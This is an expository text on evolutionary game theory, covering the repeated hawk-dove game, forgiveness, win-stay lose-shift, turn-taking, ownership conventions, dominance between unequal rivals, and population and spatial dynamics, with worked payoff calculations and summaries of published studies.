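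In hawk-dove the same tolerance can lose points. At δ = 0.9, tit-for-two-tats loses the first round to a suspicious opener and shares from then on. Its expected score is 9 points, compared with 9.47 for tit-for-tat. If half the resource is worth 1.5, its expected score rises to 13.5, while tit-for-tat's stays at 9.47. Overlooking a hawk opening earns more points when steady sharing is worth clearly more than alternating hawk and dove.

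A strategy that never plays hawk first can still be exploited. For example, any hawk can take the resource from a permanent dove. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) call a strategy nice if it is never the first to defect, and a partner if it is nice and also leaves its opponent no better option than full cooperation. They identify the partners among strategies that react to the opponent's last n moves, and show that these partners can sustain cooperation even against an opponent with a longer memory.

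### Starting with small stakes

An agent that doesn't trust its partner can play dove first over a small resource. If the first resource is worth a tenth of the usual one, a permanent hawk gains 0.2 points in the first round instead of 2. Brembs mentions a similar defence against cheats that exploit one partner and move on to the next. Cooperators can invest less each time and interact more often, until a single defection gains too little to justify searching for a new victim.

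Gradually rising stakes can also make exploitation a losing strategy. If V and C both grow by a factor g every round, the next round counts δg times as much as this one instead of δ times. An agent that alternates between hawk and dove against tit-for-tat gains 1 extra point now and risks g points in the next round, so it loses on average once δg is above 1. At δ = 0.9, growth of just over 11% a round is enough.

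The protection lasts only while the stakes are rising. They can't rise forever, and once they level off, the alternating strategy comes out slightly ahead again, as it does in the standard game. An exploiter could therefore share until the stakes level off and start exploiting then.

Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt proposed the best-known strategy of this kind, raise-the-stakes, in 1998. It invests a little at first and increases its investment only if the partner at least matches it. Timothy Killingback and Michael Doebeli replied the following year that it evolves into a defector. Both sides were arguing about how much to help a partner, where the worst outcome is that the help goes unreturned. In hawk-dove the agents can also injure each other, so neither conclusion applies directly.

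### One mistaken hawk move

Agents sometimes make mistakes or misread each other. If two tit-for-tat agents have been sharing and one plays hawk by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, and from then on they take turns playing hawk while the other plays dove. With the standard payoffs, each agent still gets the same average payoff as when they shared.

The next mistake is equally likely to make things much worse or to restore sharing. If the agent whose turn it is to play dove plays hawk, the two fight, and each then copies the other's hawk move until one of them makes another mistake. If the agent whose turn it is to play hawk plays dove, they go back to sharing.

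Over a very long relationship the pair spends a quarter of its rounds sharing, half trading places and a quarter fighting, for an average of

¼ × 1 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) = 0.5.

Making mistakes rarer doesn't raise this average, because each spell of fighting then lasts longer too. This average also equals what agents earn in the single-round game when half of them play hawk, so over a long enough relationship two agents gain nothing by copying each other.

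For other values, the average is V/2 − C/8. At C = 20 it is −1.5, far worse than the 0 an agent gets by always yielding. Severe injuries make permanent hawks easier to deter, but they also make every accidental feud more harmful.

Short relationships mostly avoid the problem. If each move has a 1% chance of coming out wrong and δ is 0.9, about 83% of relationships end before anyone makes a mistake. Sharing is easiest to enforce in long relationships, but mistakes also have more time to accumulate in them.

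Harsher rules are even worse at restoring cooperation. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) points out that two players following the grim strategy cannot return to cooperation after a single defection.

### How much forgiveness an agent can afford

Generous tit-for-tat answers a hawk move with dove some fraction of the time. Call that fraction q. Forgiving more often ends feuds sooner, but it also makes deliberate hawk moves cheaper. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund gave a formula for the most generous safe value in an endless game, which Brembs reports as the smaller of

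1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

The limit on the left keeps an agent from profiting by playing hawk once. The agent gains T − R immediately, but its partner retaliates in the next round with probability 1 − q, which costs the agent R − S. The limit is the value of q at which the gain equals the expected loss. The limit on the right keeps an agent that always plays hawk from averaging more than R, given that it gets T when its partner forgives and P when its partner doesn't.

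Under Axelrod's tournament payoffs, the limit on forgiveness is 1/3, so a player can overlook up to one defection in three. In standard hawk-dove the limit is zero, because a player gains as much by grabbing from a sharer (T − R) as it loses when the other player grabs in return (R − S). A grab therefore breaks even when retaliation is certain, and any chance of forgiveness gives the grabber a net gain.

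The limit rises quickly when half the resource is worth more than half the value of the whole. In the table, T, S and P stay fixed at 2, 0 and −1.

| Value of half the resource (R) | Largest safe q | Average number of retaliations after one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | no end until another mistake |
| 1.2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2/3 | 0.5 |

At R = 1.5, the limit on forgiveness is 0.67, so a mistaken hawk move can go unpunished about two times out of three. The limit is slightly lower when the relationship may end before a reprisal comes. At δ = 0.9, it falls to 0.63.

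With standard payoffs, the formal test allows no forgiveness, but a little still seems worthwhile in any relationship long enough to contain several mistakes. If agents forgive 10% of hawk moves, an alternator averages 1.05 points a round against them instead of 1, and a permanent hawk averages −0.7. If the alternators all open with hawk, their share of the population settles at 5%, because they do badly against each other. With a 1% error rate, the forgiving agents average about 0.99 against each other, whereas agents playing plain tit-for-tat would average 0.5.

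Nowak and Sigmund also tested forgiveness in a simulated population playing the prisoner's dilemma. As Brembs describes it, they drew 99 strategies at random, each with one chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated and another after the partner defected. They added one close to tit-for-tat, gave all 100 equal shares of the population, and let each grow in proportion to its payoff.

In Nowak and Sigmund's simulation, strategies that almost always defected did well at first by exploiting the most forgiving ones. Once those were gone, the defectors were left playing each other, and tit-for-tat spread. It then lost ground to a strategy that forgave defections with a probability near the generous limit of 1/3. Nowak and Sigmund concluded that tit-for-tat's strictness "is salutary for the community, but harms its own." Forgiveness was an advantage only after tit-for-tat had eliminated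 the defectors.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

Win-stay, lose-shift, which biologists often call Pavlov, handles mistakes without randomness. An agent repeats its last move after a good payoff (T or R) and changes it after a bad one (S or P). In this table, one agent plays hawk by mistake in round 2, and its move is listed first in each pair.

| Round | Two tit-for-tat agents | Two win-stay, lose-shift agents |
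|---|---|---|
| 1 | dove, dove | dove, dove |
| 2 | hawk (mistake), dove | hawk (mistake), dove |
| 3 | dove, hawk | hawk, hawk |
| 4 | hawk, dove | dove, dove |
| 5 | dove, hawk | dove, dove |

After the mistake, the offender has won the resource, so it plays hawk again, and the victim has lost out, so it switches to hawk. They fight once and both do badly, so both switch to dove and sharing resumes.

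That single fight is also the deterrent against playing hawk. A permanent hawk alternates between earning 2 and −1 against this rule, because its partner returns to dove after every fight. Sharing is at least as good when δ is at least V/C. An agent might instead take the resource once and then yield for good, which earns it 2 points in total, and sharing matches that when δ is at least 1/2. So sharing lasts if δ is at least the larger of V/C and 1/2. In the running example both are 1/2. Under plain tit-for-tat, sharing would not last at any δ below 1, because an agent that alternates between hawk and dove never has to fight.

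The rule is harder to sustain when fights are very dangerous. After a mistake, it requires each agent to fight, though an agent could yield, get 0 and put the fight off for a round. Fighting at once is better only if δ is at least 1 − V/C, which is 0.9 at C = 20. In shorter relationships, an agent would rather back down than follow the rule, so the threat to fight stops being credible.

The fight also lowers payoffs every time a mistake happens. These average payoffs per round assume a game that never ends, V = 2, and a 1% chance that any given move is a mistake.

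| Rule that both agents follow | C = 4 | C = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving 10% of hawk moves | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Win-stay, lose-shift became known for its success in the prisoner's dilemma, which Nowak and Sigmund (1993) called "unexpected" in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*. According to Brembs, they ran 40 simulations, each starting with players that cooperated at random, and introduced a few mutants about every hundred generations.

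More than 80% of the runs ended with a strategy close to win-stay, lose-shift dominant. In one run, defectors dominated until a strategy like tit-for-tat invaded around generation 92,000. Generous tit-for-tat replaced it, even more forgiving strategies drifted in, and defectors returned and exploited them. Tit-for-tat then invaded again, but this time win-stay, lose-shift took over and was still there at generation ten million.

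Win-stay, lose-shift persisted because it exploits players that always cooperate. When it defects against one by mistake, it scores well and keeps defecting. Unconditional cooperators therefore can't build up among win-stay, lose-shift players as they do among tit-for-tat players, so later defectors find fewer players to exploit. In hawk-dove, the same behavior would stop players that always play dove from spreading by drift.

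In the prisoner's dilemma, the rule does poorly against a permanent defector. Under Axelrod's payoffs, the defector alternates between 5 and 1, averaging 3, the same as steady cooperation. Brembs notes that a slight change to the probabilities makes the rule stable. Hawk-dove agents don't need this change in a long relationship, because a permanent hawk averages only 0.5 against the rule.

The rule also did well in an iterated hawk-dove tournament. In *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk--Dove Game*, one animal is usually the stronger fighter, and animals using some of the strategies know in advance which one it is. At least one of these informed strategies could invade each simple rule, except that none could invade Pavlov when the harm from losing a fight was 1.2 times the value of the resource. A mix of 87% Pavlov and 13% of a variant that keeps playing hawk after winning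 a fight was evolutionarily stable, although it scored less than the best informed strategy (94.3 against 99.3).

Changing Pavlov's opening move in that tournament had little effect on payoffs, because Pavlov can end a feud that its opening starts. In the running example, two Pavlov (win-stay, lose-shift) agents that both open with hawk fight once, then shift to dove and share from the second round, for 8 points each at δ = 0.9. Two copiers that both open with hawk would keep fighting and get −10 each.

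### When agents answer each other in turn

All these results assume that both agents move at the same time, but agents often take turns, as ibises do at the front of the flock. Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, studied reciprocity between players that move one after the other. They used the donation game, a form of prisoner's dilemma in which a player can give the other a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself.

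Mistakes have different effects when players alternate moves. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other copies the defection, then the first player copies that, and both go on defecting. Win-stay, lose-shift players don't recover either. They repeat a pattern of two defections followed by one cooperative move, because they never face the same last round and so never switch back together. Players using a rule called firm-but-fair, or Forgiver, do recover. They punish a defection but offer cooperation again after both have defected, so each player defects once and then both cooperate again.

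Park and colleagues first simplified the problem. If your opponent reacts only to the latest move on each side, it has already answered your previous move by the time you choose again. That move no longer affects later play, so you lose nothing by forgetting it. So to find out whether a strategy is a Nash equilibrium, they only had to test it against four others: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and its exact opposite.

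If nobody makes mistakes, the same strategies sustain cooperation whether players move together or in turn. If players do make mistakes, the timing of moves matters. Win-stay, lose-shift is evolutionarily stable when players move together, as long as b is more than twice c and errors are rare, but when players move in turn, every strategy that sustains cooperation has to randomise.

With b = 3, c = 1 and a 2% error rate, one such strategy is generous tit-for-tat, which forgives about 65% of defections. Another is a randomised firm-but-fair, which always defects after its partner alone has defected but cooperates about 65% of the time after both players have defected. None of these strategies is evolutionarily stable, because selection does not stop unconditional cooperators or tit-for-tat players from drifting in.

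Simulated evolution mostly confirmed this. When players could make errors, the cooperative strategies that evolved resumed cooperation about two-thirds of the time after mutual defection. Cooperation was consistently less common than when players moved at the same time, although the gap was often small. It was unlikely to evolve when relationships lasted fewer than about ten rounds. Cooperation did better when players strictly alternated than when chance decided who moved next.

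*Human Cooperation in the Simultaneous and the Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* reports an experiment with people that compares simultaneous and alternating play. It was prompted by earlier simulations in which win-stay, lose-shift won only when players moved simultaneously and generous tit-for-tat won when they alternated. Park and colleagues say their results corroborate that work.

The 65% figures don't transfer to contests over a resource, because in hawk-dove an agent that sees the other's hawk move before answering has an immediate reason to yield. Two tit-for-tat agents that move in turn would copy the hawk move anyway. Their first mistaken hawk move would start a fight without a period of alternating between hawk and dove, and the fight would last until one of them made another mistake.

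## When do agents take turns or defer instead of sharing?

Two agents that share could each earn more in any round by playing hawk, so only the prospect of losing future shares holds them back. When δ is below 1/2, that prospect is too weak whatever rule they follow. A fixed schedule of turns is stable for any δ, because one agent playing hawk while the other plays dove is already an equilibrium of a single round. Dominance, in which the same agent plays hawk every time, is stable for the same reason.

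Neither taking turns nor deferring wastes anything, so with the standard payoffs a pair earns as much from either as from sharing. Stark (2010), in *Dilemmas of Partial Cooperation*, describes other games in which taking turns earns the most but doesn't last. If the payoffs are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, the player whose turn it is to cooperate would rather defect, because mutual defection pays more than cooperating with a defector. When such a game lasts exactly two rounds, defecting in both is the only equilibrium. In hawk-dove, the agent whose turn it is to yield has no reason to fight, because fighting would earn it less than yielding.

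### Deciding who goes first

The agent that goes first can expect 1/δ times as much as the other, so going first matters most in short relationships. At δ = 0.5, the first agent expects 2.67 points and the second 1.33. If both insist on going first, they fight, and if both wait, they share that round but still have not settled who goes first.

Agents that can't talk can settle who plays hawk first by each tossing a coin between hawk and dove until their moves differ. From then on, they swap roles every round. Their moves differ in two of the four equally likely outcomes, so they have a 1/2 chance of starting to alternate in each round and take two rounds on average to do so. Until then, they share as often as they fight, and each averages 0 points a round. At δ = 0.9, each agent expects 9.09 points over the whole relationship, compared with 10 if they had shared from the start.

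*Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry* (Lau and Mui, 2011) analyses a strategy of this kind for several games, including chicken. The random phase is an equilibrium only if both moves are worth the same, which is not the case with a fair coin in the running example. Against a partner that tosses a coin, playing dove in the first round is worth 9.33 points and playing hawk is worth 8.85. The two moves are worth the same when each agent plays hawk about a third of the time. The agents then take slightly longer to start taking turns than with a fair coin, 2.3 rounds on average, but they fight less before that and expect 9.56 points each.

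Random play can also repair a schedule after a mistake. In *Cooperation and Coordination in the Turn-Taking Dilemma*, Neill studied a prisoner's dilemma in which T + S is greater than 2R, with T = 7, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. His example is two companies that decide in each period whether to release a new product. A release costs 2. If only one company releases, it captures a market worth 9 and the other gets nothing. Otherwise each company gets 3, minus the cost of any release. Each company earns 3 per period if neither ever releases, but averages 3.5 if they alternate.

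Tit-for-tat does poorly in this game. Neill ran a tournament of eight well-known strategies in which 1% of moves went wrong. Permanent defection came first, averaging 3.44, while a strategy that alternates regardless of its opponent averaged 3.15 and tit-for-tat averaged 2.92. Two copies of tit-for-tat never start taking turns unless one of them makes a mistake.

Neill then built a rule, the random alternator, that does start taking turns. In hawk-dove terms, an agent using it plays hawk after yielding, plays dove after taking the resource, and tosses a coin if both agents made the same move. Neill scored strategies on how well they invade others and resist invasion, testing them against 10,000 randomly chosen strategies with a two-round memory. The random alternator scored 0.892, ahead of permanent defection at 0.869 and tit-for-tat at 0.574.

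The best rule he found scored 0.986, although it was worse at coordinating. After one kind of error, two copies of it both defected for about 11 rounds before they resumed taking turns. It made up for this by exploiting strategies that cooperate about half the time regardless of how the other player acts. In a population with many such strategies, exploiting them was worth more than coordinating smoothly.

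The random alternator also works in hawk-dove. With the payoffs of the running example and a 1% chance of error per move, two agents that follow it in an endless game average 0.96 points a round, the same as with win-stay, lose-shift. A permanent hawk facing the random alternator averages 0, because it takes the resource in one round out of three and fights in the other two.

### Ownership and other signals

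Agents don't need to experiment if a cue from outside the game determines which of them should play hawk. Under the bourgeois rule, for example, the first agent to reach the resource plays hawk and the latecomer yields. The rule works even for agents that will never meet again.

If each agent is equally likely to be the owner or the intruder, agents that all follow the bourgeois rule average 1 point each and never fight. A permanent hawk among them gets 2 as the owner but has to fight as the intruder, so it averages 0.5. A permanent dove also averages 0.5, because it shares what it owns and gets nothing as the intruder. The rule is therefore evolutionarily stable as long as C is greater than V. If C were less than V, an intruder would do better to challenge the owner.

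The opposite rule, under which owners give way to intruders, passes the same test. Ownership settles the contest only because both agents interpret it the same way. *Overcoming the Tragedy of the Commune in the Hawk-Dove game* (De Beule, 2012) gives the example of male speckled wood butterflies in England, which settle territorial disputes in favour of the resident. Other researchers have reported that the same species behaves differently elsewhere.

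Robert Aumann introduced the concept of a correlated equilibrium, in which a signal indicates a move for each agent, and neither gains by deviating from its move as long as the other follows the signal. A traffic light is the usual example. Turn-taking also fits the definition, with the round number as the signal.

A signal can even get strangers to share some of the time, if each agent sees only its own recommendation. For example, a device could pick one of three outcomes with equal probability: both agents play dove, only the first plays hawk, or only the second does. An agent told to play hawk knows that the other will yield, so it obeys. An agent told to play dove knows that its opponent is equally likely to play dove or hawk. Obeying and playing hawk are then both worth 0.5 on average, so it has no reason to disobey.

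In the running example, any such device can get the agents to share in at most one meeting in three. If they shared more often, an agent told to play dove would be confident enough of meeting another dove to play hawk instead. When C is 20, the limit rises to about 82% of meetings, because guessing wrong does much more harm. This is an unusual case in which dangerous fights make steady sharing easier, and it requires a device that both agents trust.

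### How a population can learn a convention

None of this explains where a convention comes from. A butterfly could plausibly inherit the rule "residents win", but people have to learn what a "private property" sign means. De Beule asked whether agents could learn to use an arbitrary signal. Without one, doves that simply cooperate lose out to hawks. He calls this the tragedy of the commune, a term he credits to Doebeli.

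His learning agents receive a signal, either "first" or "second". For each signal, they keep one score for hawk and one for dove, and they choose between the moves in proportion to those scores. After each game, an agent shrinks both scores for the signal it received and adds its payoff to the score of the move it made, so moves with high payoffs become more likely. As more agents play hawk when first, the others do better by playing dove when second, so a small accidental preference can grow until all the agents follow it.

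Learning alone didn't always lead the population to agree on a rule, because agents explored less as they aged and some settled into different habits first. When De Beule replaced agents at random with inexperienced ones, the newcomers picked up whichever convention was emerging and strengthened it. With suitable learning settings, the population then came close to agreeing on either the bourgeois rule or its opposite.

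He also tested whether selection would favour the learners. Populations of 100 agents began with different mixtures of learners, hawks and doves, with the resource worth 2 and the fighting cost set at 3. Agents played between 500 and 4,000 games for every replacement, and more successful agents had more offspring. Across a wide range of settings, learners took over more often than expected from their initial share. When they settled on a move too quickly, they lost this advantage but did no worse than chance.

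De Beule made the problem easier by always giving the two players opposite signals. Two animals that both think they arrived first would fight under the bourgeois rule.

### When one agent is stronger

Strength can also serve as a signal, but unlike most signals it changes how much each side can expect to gain from a fight. Hall, Porter and Dawkins examined this in *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk--Dove Game*. The resource was worth 1, so two animals that shared it got 0.5 each. The winner of a fight got 0.9, the full value minus 0.1 for fighting, while the loser lost 0.2, 0.6 or 1.2, depending on the tournament. They drew each animal's chance of winning uniformly between 0 and 1 and kept it fixed for a contest of 1,000 rounds. Payoffs in each round counted 0.995 times as much as those in the round before.

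Sixteen strategies competed, and each pairing ran for 10,000 contests. Nine strategies, including tit-for-tat and Pavlov, ignored the animals' strength. The other seven were given each animal's chance of winning from the start.

Only one strategy, which combined tit-for-tat with deference, was evolutionarily stable on its own at all three costs. If a fight would leave the weaker animal worse off than yielding, the weaker always yields and the stronger always plays hawk. If both would do better by fighting than by yielding, they play tit-for-tat, unless the stronger animal expects more from fighting than from sharing, in which case it always plays hawk.

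The table shows what two animals do when both follow this strategy. The ranges are the stronger animal's chance of winning a fight, and the figures in brackets are the proportion of all pairs in each range. Both follow from the thresholds that Hall, Porter and Dawkins derive.

| Cost of losing | Always share | Fight in every round after the first | Weaker animal always yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | below 64% (27%) | 64% to 82% (36%) | above 82% (36%) |
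| 0.6 | below 60% (20%) | never | above 60% (80%) |
| 1.2 | never | never | always |

So sharing requires both cheap fights and evenly matched rivals, and even with the cheapest fights only about a quarter of pairs share.

Low fighting costs favour sharing because they make the weaker animal's threat to fight believable. If the cost is 0.6 and the stronger animal wins 55% of fights, a fight is worth an average of 0.225 to the stronger animal and 0.075 to the weaker one. The weaker animal would rather fight than yield and get nothing, and the stronger one would rather share than fight, so tit-for-tat keeps them sharing. If the stronger animal wins 70% of fights, a fight is worth an average of −0.15 to the weaker one. The weaker animal then does better to yield, and the stronger one can take everything.

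When fighting does the least harm, some pairs fight continually. If the stronger animal wins 70% of fights, it gains an average of 0.57 per fight, more than the 0.5 it would get by sharing. The weaker animal gains an average of 0.13, which is still more than it would get by yielding.

When the cost of fighting is 1.2, a fight between perfectly matched animals is worth −0.15 to each, so neither can credibly threaten to fight for its share. One has to yield, and even the smallest known difference in strength decides which. Strength then settles the contest much as ownership does under the bourgeois rule.

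For evenly matched animals, the contest is a prisoner's dilemma at the two lower costs, because fighting has a higher payoff than yielding. Only the highest cost produces a hawk-dove game (T > R > S > P), and animals using the stable strategy in that game never share. In general, the stable strategy produces only dominance when the winner's and loser's costs add up to more than the resource is worth. In the running example, they add up to twice its value.

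Sharing is still possible in hawk-dove. The rule that makes an offender yield forever can sustain it when δ is at least 1/2, but agents must remember who broke the agreement. The strategies in this tournament couldn't do that because they reacted only to the previous round and what they knew about strength.

Sharing also came closer to surviving than the overall result suggests. One of the informed strategies copies its rival's moves unless one animal is strong enough to prefer fighting to sharing, in which case that animal gets everything. At both higher costs, this strategy scored 99.3 against itself, as much as steady sharing would bring, and no other strategy scored more against it. But a strategy that yields whenever it expects to lose by fighting, even to a weaker rival, also scored 99.3 against the copying strategy, so selection wouldn't keep it out. Once the yielding strategy was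 common, an animal that played hawk whenever it was the stronger would do well, scoring 131.5 against it at the highest cost. Mouse creates the same problem among Retaliators in Maynard Smith and Price's simulations.

Sharing is harder to establish in a population where the stronger animal always takes the resource. At the highest cost, a tit-for-tat animal that joined such a population averaged −16.3, because it retaliated against every hawk move by stronger rivals and lost most of those fights.

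### Learning who is stronger by fighting

Animals often can't tell who is stronger without fighting, so Hall, Porter and Dawkins ran further tournaments that added 16 learning strategies to the nine simple ones. These strategies begin with no information about the rival and learn from each fight. As a learner becomes more certain of its chances, its behaviour approaches that of the stable strategy above.

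The most cautious learners gave up too soon. One kind estimates its chance of winning as

(1 + wins)/(2 + fights).

An animal that loses its first fight lowers its estimate of its chance of winning from 1/2 to 1/3. When the cost of losing is 0.6, it yields permanently once its estimate falls below 0.4, so one unlucky defeat can make the stronger animal subordinate. A bolder animal starts as though it had already won four fights and yields only after seven straight losses. This boldness leads weak animals into more fights they are likely to lose, but it helps strong ones avoid yielding because of early bad luck.

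Too much boldness was also a weakness when fights were costly. Five learners of intermediate boldness resisted every rival at all three costs, although some strategies that scored equally well could still drift in. All five started by playing hawk in every round and backed off only if they kept losing, so a period of fighting led to a stable relationship with few or no fights. The fighting lasted longer when an animal's chance of winning was close to one of the thresholds at which its best behaviour changes.

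The grim strategy also held out against the learners. A learner has to play hawk to find out how strong it is, and that first hawk move ends the sharing permanently. Even a strong learner usually earned less than it would have by always playing dove. But unconditional doves can drift in among grim agents, as they can among tit-for-tat agents.

### Contest or turn-taking

In *Dangerous games and the emergence of social structure*, Crowley (2001) used a computer to evolve strategies for repeated hawk-dove contests instead of choosing them in advance. In these games, too, animals gained most on average when one was daring and the other careful. Stable dominance was more common when both animals knew each other's size, when they remembered earlier encounters, and when fights were especially dangerous.

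Two kinds of memory-based strategy evolved. Under a contest strategy, the winner keeps playing hawk and the loser keeps yielding. Under a turn-taking strategy, the two animals swap roles after every encounter. Turn-taking did better when fights were not very harmful and animals either couldn't judge each other's strength or were about equally strong.

A 2011 extension of Crowley's model also let the length of fights evolve. The simulated animals lived in groups of ten, and each pair met ten times. During a fight, both animals received noisy information about which was stronger, and an animal gave up once it had enough evidence that it was weaker. One inherited number determined whether winning made an animal more or less willing to fight the same rival next time.

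When the resource was worth little, either strategy could take over and then keep the other out. Contest animals fought longer because the winner would keep the resource from then on. Turn-takers gave up quickly because their first fight only settled who went first. Among themselves, turn-takers earned more because they wasted less on fighting. A mixed pair kept fighting because the turn-taker repeatedly claimed a turn that its rival wouldn't give up. The contest animal usually did better in these pairs.

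Evenly matched animals each lost 1 point per round of fighting. Turn-taking did not evolve when the resource was worth more than 4 points, because a more valuable resource justified longer fights and turn-takers lost more of these fights. Turn-taking could evolve over a wider range when animals had worse information about strength, when each pair met fewer times and when groups were larger, because these conditions made it harder to establish who was stronger.

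Animals in the model could not split the resource. If neither wanted to fight, one of them, chosen at random, got all of it. The model therefore compares turn-taking with dominance but not with sharing. The modelers knew of laboratory experiments in which animals took turns, but of no study that had found animals taking turns over a resource that one of them could keep for itself.

### Whether dominance counts as restraint

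Dominance prevents fights as effectively as sharing does, and it requires no trust or patience. If restraint only means not fighting, dominance is its most dependable form. If restraint means playing dove, however, only the subordinate shows it, because the dominant agent takes everything in every round.

The subordinate yields only because fighting would be worse. Its payoff of 0 is the lowest the folk theorem allows. Unlike an agent that shares or takes turns, it gets nothing back later for what it gives up now.

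Averages can hide this inequality. At the highest cost in the tournaments with known strength, the stable strategy scored 99.3 against itself, the same as two constant sharers would score. But in each pair, the stronger animal got about 199 and the weaker one got nothing. A strategy that yields when weak and takes everything when strong averages as much as constant sharing, so selection doesn't favor sharing, even though the weaker animal would do better under it.

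The averages match only because half the resource is worth half as much as the whole. If half is worth 1.5 in the running example, two agents that share earn 3 points a round between them, while dominance still earns them 2. Dominance remains an equilibrium for any δ, so a pair can get stuck in it even though sharing would earn them more.

A payoff of 0 for yielding is also accurate only if going without does the subordinate no lasting harm. An animal that always yields food may starve. Once its payoff for yielding falls below −1 a round, it does better to fight for an average of −1. A dominant agent that wants to avoid fights then has to leave its rival some of the resource.

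## How does restraint spread or break down in a population?

A rule that keeps two agents sharing also has to survive among agents that follow other rules. Biologists usually model this with replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than average become more common, either because successful agents have more offspring or because others copy them. If x is a strategy's share of the population, f is its average payoff and F is the average payoff of the whole population, its share grows at the rate

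x(f − F).

The equation assumes a very large population in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. It describes only how the shares of existing strategies change, so a new strategy has to arrive by mutation or from outside.

### Hawks, doves and tit-for-tat

The table covers a population of permanent hawks, permanent doves and tit-for-tat agents, with the payoffs of the running example and δ = 0.9. Each entry is the total payoff that the agent on the left expects from a whole relationship.

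| | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −10 | 20 | −7 |
| Dove | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | −9 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose a population has no hawks, only a share t of tit-for-tat agents and the rest doves, which never retaliate. Everybody earns 10. A hawk that enters expects 20(1 − t) − 7t, which is less than 10 when t is above 10/27, or about 37%. Hawks therefore can't invade even when nearly two-thirds of the population are doves.

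The general threshold is V/(δ(V + C)). At C = 20 it is only about 10%, because a few agents that fight back are then enough to make hawk a losing strategy.

But the retaliators lose points by providing this protection, and the doves don't. If hawks make up a share h of the population, a dove expects 10 − 10h and a tit-for-tat agent expects 10 − 19h. Doves are ahead by 9h wherever there are any hawks, because an agent that yields to a hawk gets 0 and one that fights back loses a point a round. At C = 20 the gap is 81h, so more dangerous fights reduce the number of retaliators a population needs but also make their share fall faster.

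When there are no hawks, doves and tit-for-tat agents earn the same, so their shares of the population can drift. Each time a few hawks arrive and fail to spread, tit-for-tat agents lose more than doves do, so the next hawks meet fewer tit-for-tat agents. Once tit-for-tat agents make up less than 37% of the population, hawks can spread, and the population ends up half hawks and half doves.

In that mixture hawks and doves each earn 5, while a lone tit-for-tat agent earns 0.5. It can't get started alone, so reciprocity needs a critical mass. The growth equations show how large. Writing h, d and t for the three shares, every path the population can take satisfies

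h/d = 1 − 17(t/d) + K(t/d)^(10/9),

where K depends on the starting point. The hawks die out if the path reaches h = 0 while t/d is still above 10/17. If tit-for-tat agents enter the half-and-half mixture and displace hawks and doves equally, they have to make up about 43% of the population to drive the hawks out.

If hawks, doves and tit-for-tat agents each start as a third of the population, hawks do worst at first and fall to just under 20%. Meanwhile, doves increase relative to tit-for-tat agents, and hawks then recover to half the population. When doves and tit-for-tat agents start in equal numbers, restraint lasts only if hawks make up less than about 10% of the population.

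If there were no doves, tit-for-tat would outscore hawks whatever the share of each in the population. It scores −9 against a hawk, where another hawk would score −10, and it scores 10 against another tit-for-tat player, where a hawk would score −7.

In the prisoner's dilemma, hitting back at a defector scores higher than tolerating exploitation, so retaliators increase relative to unconditional cooperators when defectors are present. With Axelrod's tournament payoffs and δ = 0.9, a cooperator gets 0 against a permanent defector and tit-for-tat gets 9. The gap happens to be the same size as in the running example, but here it favours the retaliators. Tit-for-tat also needs a much smaller share of the population to invade defectors, anything above 1/17, or about 6%.

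These calculations leave out mistakes and subtler exploiters, such as the agent that alternates between hawk and dove. Both would make it harder for tit-for-tat to succeed.

### Neighbours on a grid

Real agents often meet whoever is nearby. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May put players of the prisoner's dilemma on a square grid, where each played only its neighbours and then copied the most successful one. Cooperators survived by forming clusters where they mostly met each other. Many researchers concluded that interacting only with neighbours promotes cooperation in general.

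Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in 2004 that placing players on a grid often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game. Their result depends on a ratio of costs to benefits that in hawk-dove equals V/C, the share of hawks in a population that mixes freely. According to Doebeli and Hauert, doves do better on a grid than in a freely mixing population only when this ratio is low. At moderate values they do worse, and at high values they disappear, although some would survive if everyone met at random.

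In the running example, whether a cluster of doves grows depends on its shape. Suppose each agent plays its eight neighbours. A dove earns 1 for each neighbouring dove, while a hawk earns 2 for each neighbouring dove and loses 1 for each neighbouring hawk. Along a straight front between doves and hawks, a dove has five dove neighbours and earns 5, while the hawk facing it has three and earns 1, so hawks copy doves and the cluster grows. But agents don't all copy at once, so the front becomes ragged. A hawk that ends up beside five doves earns 7, more than the doves on a straight front, and hawks start to spread into the cluster.

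EvoLudo, a website with interactive tutorials on these models, shows the same sequence starting from a broad stripe of cooperators. The cooperators first expand, growing branches into the defectors' territory. Defectors then enter through the irregular boundary and reduce the stripe to something like a skeleton. Isolated cooperators can survive because in this game it is best to do the opposite of your neighbours. The thin branches have long edges where defectors can exploit cooperators. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, cooperators survive in compact blocks.

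### How agents copy each other

Doebeli and Timothy Killingback had already studied hawks and doves on a grid in 1996 and found fewer hawks than in a mixed population. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) tried to explain such contradictions in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* by simulating the standard two-player games on several networks, with several rules for changing strategy.

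The two hawk-dove studies used different rules for copying neighbours. In the 1996 study, each agent copied its best-scoring neighbour if that neighbour had done better than it had. In the 2004 study, copying was probabilistic, and an agent was more likely to copy a neighbour that was further ahead.

Roca and colleagues found that the effect of living on a grid depends heavily on the rule, whereas Doebeli and Hauert had described their result as robust to changes in it. Roca and colleagues also criticised an earlier survey by Hauert, whose simulations with chance-based rules had run for less than a tenth of the time they needed to settle. Still, a later review, *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), keeps part of the 2004 finding. Under both rules, the grid helped cooperation when the temptation to defect was low and hindered it when the temptation was high.

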